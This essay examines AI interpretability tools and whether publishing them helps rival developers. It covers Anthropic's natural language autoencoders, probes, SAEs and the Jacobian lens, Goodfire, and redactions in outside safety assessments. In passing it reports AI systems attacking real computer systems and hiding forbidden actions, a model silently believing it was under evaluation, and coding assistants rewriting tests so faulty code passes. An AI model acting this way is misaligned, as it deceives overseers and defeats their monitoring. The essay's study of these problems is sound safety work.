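Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December) that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its focus from fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks to work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This work includes monitoring for misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind had made a similar change a year earlier.

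Lindsey gives two practical reasons. First, models now do more of their thinking without writing it down, so their written reasoning reveals less. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Second, Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time, such as whether it believed a real system was part of a test.

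One of Anthropic's newer tools describes a language model's activations in plain English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together, one to turn an activation into a written description and the other to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Both copies receive a higher reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. The training doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, but the team found that they became more informative as training continued.

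The tool helped Anthropic diagnose safety-relevant behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. It also revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. In a separate test, AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with the tool did better than those without it, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code, along with trained versions of the tool for popular open-weight models, so competitors can use it on their own systems.

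These methods begin with a finished model, but Goodfire is also trying to predict faults before training. It is using Olmo, a language model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes the training pipeline as well as the weights. Ai2 calls the method "predictive data debugging". Before the developer pays for a full run, the method forecasts which behaviours preference training will strengthen or weaken.

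In preference training, each example pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one, and the model learns to favour answers like the preferred one. It may also learn incidental differences between the two. Suppose 1,000 of the examples contain a risky request, and the preferred answer complies in 600 of them while the rejected answer complies in 400. The people who chose the answers may have been judging style, but training will still push the model towards compliance. Developers could detect the imbalance before training by using a classifier to measure compliance across the dataset.

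Preference training similarly improved Olmo's general capabilities but also made it more likely to comply with harmful requests. Goodfire tested whether its method could help trace a known fault like this to its source, and whether it could reveal changes nobody had thought to look for.

When an engineer searches a dataset with a probe, the model has to read the data first, so a probe on an 8-billion-parameter model takes about as much compute as a judge model of the same size reading the same text. Probes take less compute than judges when the engineer is looking for many behaviours, because 100 linear probes can share one set of activations and together add less than a million operations per token. Text search and embeddings take even less, and they have already matched SAEs in some investigations. Activations are most useful for debugging when the cause of a problem isn't visible in the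 text.

### Is faster debugging a safety gain?

Fixing a fault in a model can make it safer, more capable or both, depending on the fault. Removing a tendency to help with cyberattacks mainly protects the public, while stopping the model from switching languages mid-answer mainly benefits customers. Many fixes do both. For example, a coding assistant becomes more useful and more trustworthy if it stops deleting the wrong files or rewriting tests so that its faulty programs pass.

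Even a repair aimed purely at safety can increase capability indirectly. If preference training makes a model like Olmo both more capable and more likely to cause harm, its developer can accept the harm, or weaken the training and lose some of the improvement. But if debugging identifies the few examples that cause the harm, the developer can remove them and keep most of the improvement.

Interpretability tools can also save time in debugging. Goodfire compares training to "an astronomically expensive lottery ticket", because developers only learn what their choices did after they train a model and evaluate it. If each attempt cost $1 million and took a week, and engineers needed six attempts to find the source of a fault by trial and error, a tool that cut this to two would save $4 million and four weeks. The engineers could spend that time on safety or on the next model.

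The size of this effect is unknown. To measure it, a developer could give two teams the same faulty model, allow only one of them to use activations, and compare how many training runs each needed. Anthropic has run a somewhat similar exercise in diagnosis, in which teams searched for a flaw that colleagues had planted. Amodei reports that several teams succeeded and that some of them made productive use of interpretability tools. This doesn't show how much longer they would have taken without the tools.

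Persona vectors have a similar dual use, since developers can use them to keep a bad trait out of a model while it learns useful skills. How much a published debugging tool helps a competitor depends on the faults in the competitor's own models. The competitor won't learn from the tool how to design a better model, but may be able to use it to finish a design it already has.

### What the market evidence shows

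In April 2025, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would seek a "unique advantage" from interpretability. He also argued that it could make AI usable in safety-critical work, where a few mistakes could be very harmful and nobody can yet set firm limits on a model's errors. Anthropic was already investing in interpretability start-ups.

Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding*, a leaflet for business customers, describes the benefits mostly as possibilities. Companies "might" get more precise control of a model's outputs, warnings about deceptive or dangerous ones, and an audit trail showing how the model reached a decision. The leaflet says much work remains before the techniques are practical. Lindsey, writing some 19 months after Amodei's essay, gives safety as the purpose of the team's current work. Other parts of Anthropic may be developing commercial uses, but these documents don't show that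 the advantage Amodei predicted exists yet.

An audit trail is also harder to provide than a monitor. A probe can warn that an answer is probably false, which is enough for a customer who wants to filter out bad answers. But a lender has to give the real reason for refusing a mortgage, which a probe can't establish because it detects only correlation. Probes are the technology closest to being a product, but they would not open the regulated markets Amodei described.

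Goodfire is better evidence that companies will pay for interpretability. *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, Latent Space's interview with two Goodfire staff, describes business customers already using the company's technology. On 5 February 2026, Goodfire announced that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion.

OpenAI later considered buying Goodfire for at least four times as much. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026. OpenAI staff were then trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* adds that the talks also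 covered a possible partnership. Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Goodfire.

The reported price shows that OpenAI, a leading developer, thought interpretability might be worth billions of dollars, but not what it expected to get for the money. If a company spends $50 billion a year on computing, a tool that made all of it 10 per cent more productive would be worth $5 billion in the first year. A tool with a 10 per cent chance of preventing a security disaster that would cost $50 billion would also be worth $5 billion. The first would be a large capability gain and the second a safety gain.

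A buyer might also want to hire the staff or keep them from a competitor. The timing of the talks suggests that OpenAI was at least partly interested in explaining the breaches. Exploring a purchase is weaker evidence than completing one, and a valuation from a funding round reflects investors' hopes. Neither figure measures how much better any model has become.

In one respect, a high price for Goodfire is evidence that publishing interpretability research doesn't give competitors most of its benefit. Anyone can read Goodfire's papers for free, so a company willing to pay $5 billion for Goodfire must expect to gain something the papers don't provide. That could be skilled people, unpublished methods, software that works on very large models, or control over who else gets them.

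### A supplier to rival developers

Goodfire has connections with several competing AI developers. Anthropic is one of its backers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that will evaluate OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring systems. The others are Apollo Research, METR, which measures the capabilities of AI systems, and Transluce, which builds tools for examining them. Goodfire has also worked on Olmo and trained its hallucination probes on a Google model.

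This means knowledge can leak between companies without being published. An assessor who learns at one company that a certain kind of reward makes models hide their mistakes will know to check for it at the next. The assessor can use that knowledge there without revealing a secret or copying a file. Trained probes don't transfer between models, but assessors can easily reuse what they've learned about which methods work. Consultants and auditors in other industries spread good practice in much the same way.

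OpenAI's arrangements include a secure on-site environment, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. These measures can limit the movement of documents and people, but they are less effective at limiting the spread of general know-how. They also have a downside for safety, because an assessor who is not allowed to apply lessons from one developer to another will miss faults that both share.

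Even if a supplier sold leading developers only monitoring tools and refused to help them train models, it would be hard to keep the two uses separate, as Goodfire's own research shows. The hallucination system uses probes to flag false claims and closely related probes to reward the model for fixing them. A developer that bought the monitor and hired a few competent engineers could build the reward without the supplier's help.

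Who owns the supplier also affects which developers gain. If Goodfire improves its tools at OpenAI and then offers them to everyone, all its clients may advance without any gaining a lead. If OpenAI had bought Goodfire, it could have kept the tools for itself, which would have reduced leakage to rivals but increased OpenAI's advantage over them. Anthropic, which helped finance the tools, might have lost access. The acquisition would also have made Goodfire unsuitable as an independent assessor of OpenAI.

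## What developers publish and what they withhold

Developers know better than outsiders how much interpretability has helped them, so what they publish and withhold is evidence of how much they think a rival could gain. A company that expected its methods to improve a competitor's models would have a commercial reason to keep them secret. But the evidence is indirect, because companies also publish work they expect rivals to use and withhold work that would help rivals little.

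### The main releases

In June 2024, alongside its paper on a GPT-4 SAE, OpenAI released SAE code and a set of SAEs trained on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that anyone could already download. Readers could browse some features of the GPT-4 SAE on a website, but OpenAI did not release the SAE itself.

That summer, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs for its open-weight Gemma 2 models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger successor that covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Its largest SAEs have a million features, and every SAE also comes in a version adapted to the chat model. Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) lets people explore safety-related features of the largest chat model in a web browser.

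Anthropic released a library for circuit tracing in May 2025. Members of its Fellows programme, which supports researchers on safety projects supervised by company staff, built the library for small open-weight models from Google and Meta. In 2026 the company published the Jacobian lens, a new way of reading activations, and a second Fellows project released an improved version with code.

Alibaba is the main Chinese developer to have released SAEs. Its *Qwen-Scope* collection has 14 groups of SAEs, each with one SAE per layer.

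| Developer and date | What it released | Model | Licence | What it kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2024 | SAE code and weights | GPT-2 small | MIT | The 16-million-feature SAE for GPT-4 |
| Google DeepMind, July 2024 | Gemma Scope SAEs | Gemma 2 | CC-BY-4.0 | The training text, and any SAEs for Gemini |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Circuit-tracing library | Small Gemma and Llama models | MIT | The 30-million-feature transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku |
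| Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Gemma Scope 2 SAEs and transcoders | Gemma 3 | CC-BY-4.0 | The training text, and any SAEs for Gemini |
| Alibaba, May 2026 | Qwen-Scope SAEs | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | None named in the release overview | The training text and one filtering threshold |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Code, trained lenses and a demonstration of the J++ lens | Qwen3.6-27B in the demonstration | None named in the announcement | Any lenses for Claude |

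The MIT and CC-BY-4.0 licences allow commercial use as long as the user gives credit. A competitor can therefore use most of these tools in its own development without asking permission.

### What the Jacobian lens reads

A language model's last layer turns its activation into a score for every possible next token. Activations in earlier layers don't translate so directly into words, and the Jacobian lens estimates the translation. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. If x is the activation at a middle layer and y is the activation at the end, then

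Δy ≈ JΔx.

J differs from one token to the next, so the lens uses its average over many positions. It multiplies x by this average and converts the result into a list of likely tokens. On the Dallas prompt, a lens at a middle layer might put "Texas" near the top of the list, although the model answers only "Austin".

Some positions give very noisy Jacobians, which spoil the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, sort the activations at each layer into groups, compute a Jacobian for each group and combine them with learned weights. The weights mostly serve to discard the groups that give poor readings. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that this version, the J++ lens, reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

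The lens is small. For a model with activations of 5,120 numbers, it needs one matrix of about 26 million numbers per layer, while Alibaba's SAE for a layer of that width has about 839 million. To make a lens for its own model, a competitor has to calculate how the model's outputs respond to changes in its activations, which any company that trains models already has the software to do.

### Does the pattern hold?

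Developers appear to share methods, and trained artefacts for open-weight models, but not full feature dictionaries for their leading closed models. Every row of the table fits this pattern, as does Anthropic's release of natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in plain English.

Outsiders couldn't repeat Anthropic's exercise in finding a flaw planted in a model, because they had no access to the model's internals. The company later released an open-source replication so that they could, as described on its *Alignment Science Blog*.

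OpenAI and Anthropic have both let readers browse selected features of their closed models, and Anthropic has published circuit diagrams for Claude 3.5 Haiku. These show what some features respond to, but outsiders can't compute the features without the weights of the SAE or transcoder.

Developers also withhold some details of their open releases. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* lists both Gemma Scope collections and Qwen-Scope as trained on proprietary text. Before training, the Qwen Team removed extremely large activations, most of which came from the first token of a text, where attention sinks form. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the team did not specify the threshold for removal, so anyone testing these SAEs has to choose their own.

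Such gaps make the work harder to reproduce but do little to stop a competitor. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* presents SAEs for the chat versions of Qwen3, trained on a public dataset, FineWeb-Edu. It also covers the outputs of the attention and MLP layers, which Qwen-Scope leaves out.

Companies publish their methods but withhold their dictionaries, which is weaker evidence that they worry about leakage than it first appears. The methods would help rivals more, since a dictionary is of little use without access to the model's activations.

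One method has passed from OpenAI to Alibaba in this way. SAEs often have "dead" features that never become active, and in 2024 Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published an extra training penalty that reduces their number. Alibaba's Qwen Team adopted the penalty two years later, citing Gao and colleagues, and reports almost no dead features. It also limits each activation to a fixed number of active features, a design that McDougall and colleagues credit to OpenAI's paper. The Qwen Team then used the SAEs in further training to make its models less likely to switch languages or repeat themselves.

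Those improvements were narrow, and simpler methods might have matched them. But they are a documented case of one company's safety research contributing to a competitor's product development, and this did not require OpenAI to release anything about GPT-4's features.

Google has borrowed from rivals too. Gemma Scope 2 includes cross-layer transcoders, which Anthropic introduced. McDougall and colleagues trained them with a variant of fast code written by Leo Gao, first author of OpenAI's SAE paper. Neuronpedia is now adding support for circuit tracing with Google's new artefacts, so anyone will be able to use Anthropic's technique on Google's model.

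### Why companies keep closed-model dictionaries

Competition is one possible reason, because a dictionary reveals facts about the model it describes. Each feature direction has as many numbers as the activation, so its length gives away the width of the model, and a full set of SAEs gives away the number of layers. A common approximation puts the parameters of a standard transformer at 12 × layers × width². Qwen3.5-27B has 64 layers and a width of 5,120, so the formula gives

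12 × 64 × 5,120² ≈ 20 billion.

The true figure is about 27 billion, so a rival would learn roughly how big the model was, which developers of closed models usually keep secret. The estimate fails for a mixture-of-experts model, which has many more parameters than its width suggests. A rival might also get hints about the training data from the feature labels.

Security is another reason to withhold a feature dictionary, since it could help attackers evade a company's monitors. It would help only modestly, because attackers couldn't see whether a request activated a monitored feature.

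A labelled dictionary of a model's features would be much more useful to someone who had stolen the model than to someone without its weights. A thief could look up the features involved in refusing dangerous requests and suppress them. The thief could probably also remove the refusals by fine-tuning, so the dictionary would save time more than it would add a new ability. Anyone can already use both methods on open-weight models.

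Cost may matter most for a full dictionary, because the company might not have one. Alibaba's SAEs for Qwen3.5-27B have 81,920 features per layer. Each feature has 5,120 parameters in the encoder and another 5,120 in the decoder, so a set covering all 64 layers has about 54 billion parameters, twice as many as the model. Alibaba trained two such sets at different levels of sparsity.

Tools that span several layers take even more compute to train. McDougall and colleagues explain that a cross-layer transcoder's parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers, because every layer's features can contribute to every later layer. Moving from the 26 layers of the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model to the 62 layers of the largest one multiplies the number of layer pairs by about 5.6, and the larger model's greater width adds still more parameters. Google released complete cross-layer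 transcoders only for the two smallest models. OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4 covered a single layer, and Anthropic's best-known circuit study used one of its lightweight models, so neither company was necessarily deciding whether to release a complete map of a leading model.

A company would act the same way for any of these reasons, and none of the companies has said which one was decisive. Only the competitive reason implies that a company expects publication to give competitors new capabilities.

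### Stated policies

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, divides the company's research into three categories:

- Capabilities research makes models better at any sort of task. It includes work on efficiency and on better algorithms for reinforcement learning.
- Alignment capabilities research develops training methods that make models more helpful, honest and harmless.
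- Alignment science tests how well those methods work and whether models are really aligned. Mechanistic interpretability belongs here.

Anthropic says it generally doesn't publish capabilities research because it doesn't want to speed up AI progress. It doesn't say this about its other two categories of research, although it acknowledges that one of them, alignment capabilities research, is often economically valuable.

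The policy sorts projects by their aim, although leakage depends on their effect. Suppose Anthropic's interpretability team traced a circuit and discovered that Claude could skip a tenth of its computation. The tracing would be alignment science, but the method for skipping computation would be efficiency research, which Anthropic would normally not publish. The public record could therefore understate how much interpretability has improved Claude. However, if the method stays inside Anthropic, Claude becomes more capable without any leakage.

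Amodei gave a simpler account in March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he called understanding what goes on inside models "a public good that benefits everyone". He said Anthropic had "published all of our work on it" so that others could benefit, despite fierce commercial competition.

The claim that Anthropic publishes all its interpretability work is plausible if "work" means methods and findings, but false if it includes everything the team has built. Anthropic lists 35 interpretability articles on its website, and the team publishes even preliminary results in *Circuits Updates*, where it asks readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, though outsiders can't check whether the company has findings that it never wrote up. But Anthropic has not released the transcoder for Claude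 3.5 Haiku or the SAEs behind Golden Gate Claude.

Amodei also told the audience that interpretability had no commercial value for about the first four years and that some was only beginning to appear "in the distance". So Anthropic adopted its open approach when it thought it had little to lose. A month later, Amodei wrote that the company would try to gain a "unique advantage" from interpretability. That aim is compatible with the open approach if Anthropic expects the advantage to come from its staff, its unreleased tools and its access to Claude, but not if the advantage depends on methods that rivals don't have.

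Google DeepMind seems to have become more cautious about publishing in general. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had added layers of review and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, partly to protect its competitive position. The rules have not stopped its interpretability team from publishing. The team released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, the same month as its long statement about its change of strategy. In 2026 the company published the design of the probes that monitor Gemini and the share of attacks they miss.

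The Gemma Scope 2 paper is dated 16 September 2025, and the release followed in December. If the authors finished the paper by that date, the delay was about three months, half as long as the reported embargo. Google DeepMind may not consider interpretability strategic, or it may review each paper and approve most of them. Published papers can't show which is true, because they don't reveal how many others the reviewers turned down.

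Companies may also be most willing to share the tools they value least. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team has made fundamental SAE research a lower priority, yet the team still released hundreds of SAEs. A company loses little by giving away a tool that has disappointed it. The Gemini probes are a better test of openness because Google relies on them in a commercial product. Google shared their design and results but not the trained probes.

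### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

When Anthropic thinks leakage is a serious risk, it restricts what can be published, as it did with a report by METR. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic gave METR internal data but kept the right to redact anything that wasn't public. METR could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the redacted material.

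METR was able to publish its main conclusions, including that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR reports that the company did so out of concern that the confidential details might speed up its competitors.

A British parliamentary committee then asked about the basis for the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, says in a reply dated 4 December that the information is also "highly commercially sensitive" and declines to give the committee the full report. White accepts that withholding the information makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and calls this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

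The two reasons are hard to separate, because a company that wanted to slow the whole field would redact the same pages as one that only wanted to stay ahead of its rivals. Either way, Anthropic accepted some damage to its credibility to keep the evidence private.

Earlier in the year, METR studied the risk that AI agents inside four companies might escape human control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Anthropic took part in both assessments, so the difference in redaction probably reflects the subject more than a general habit of secrecy. Evidence about how a company speeds up its research is more useful to a competitor than evidence about whether its agents misbehave.

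Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It says the company can't publish some safety information because it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Its examples of commercially sensitive information are compute and training, and it doesn't mention interpretability.

### OpenAI's terms for outside assessors

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors in September, including that it should have time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. The agreements it announced in November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce also provide for disclosure periods. Computer security researchers similarly report flaws privately so that the owner can fix them before attackers learn of them. Such a delay protects users and gives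 the company time to prepare its response, but it doesn't keep the finding from competitors for long.

OpenAI's right to request redactions could have a more lasting effect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for Apollo Research:

- OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.
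- Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.
- Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.
- If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. Readers will at least know that something is missing, as they do with METR's report on Anthropic.

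Goodfire's part of the programme concerns interpretability most directly. Its researchers will examine the internals of OpenAI's models to monitor and debug training runs. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work.

The arrangement fits the pattern in the table. The public may get general lessons, while OpenAI gets the details of which data or rewards caused which faults. A rival would probably want those details more than a list of GPT's features, because the same reward could cause the same fault in another company's model.

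NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the "employee level" access that Altman had promised. Restrictions meant to protect commercial secrets can prevent assessors from finding safety problems. Giving assessors full access but strictly limiting what they can publish could avoid part of this conflict. Soares hoped for a similar arrangement, in which a trusted group of researchers could share results privately.

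### Low leakage or accepted leakage

Publishing a method shows only that a company expects the benefits, including any benefit to the public that it cares about, to be larger than its losses to competitors. The expected loss could still be large. A company that expects to lose $1 million to competitors and gain $2 million in other ways will publish, and so will one that expects to lose $20 million and gain $40 million.

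Publishing has several benefits that developers can weigh against leakage, including outside help with their research. McDougall and colleagues say the quality of the research that followed the first Gemma Scope encouraged them to release the second. The J++ lens includes an improvement from the R-lens, a variant of Anthropic's method posted on LessWrong, so Anthropic's researchers have already benefited from public discussion of their idea. Publishing also helps a company recruit. The Anthropic Fellows who built the circuit-tracing library and the J++ lens learned the company's methods while building tools it could use.

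Alibaba has a further reason to publish, since it wants people to build on Qwen. *Qwen-Scope* says the release is meant to accelerate practical work on models. Every company that uses the SAEs must also use a Qwen model, so Alibaba may see most of the resulting capability gains as good for its business.

Anthropic has also given a safety reason to accept that its research may help competitors. *Core Views on AI Safety* argues that if alignment research makes models more valuable, other developers may invest more in making their models safe. A rival's commercial gain would then be part of how the research improves safety. The argument appears in a discussion of training methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, but it applies equally well to a probe that detects false claims.

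Developers sometimes seem to publish research even when they expect it to help competitors. Google DeepMind's researchers wrote their paper on Gemini probes for other frontier developers, who could save a great deal of money on monitoring by copying the design. Anthropic published persona vectors, which a competitor could offer to customers who fine-tune models on messy data. Both commercial uses were easy to foresee, so the companies probably accepted some leakage to competitors in return for wider use of a safety tool, a better reputation or both.

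It seems more likely that Anthropic publishes its work on circuit tracing and SAEs because it judges that leakage is low. It withheld evidence about its research speed even though this made METR's report harder to verify, so it does take leakage into account when it expects a lot of it. Yet it has shared its tracing methods freely for years. The comparison is imperfect, because the redacted evidence may include figures on computing and staff productivity that companies in any industry would protect. The comparison also reflects Anthropic's beliefs about present methods. Amodei thought in 2025 that their commercial value was only starting to appear, and the company has made no binding promise to keep publishing if that value becomes large.
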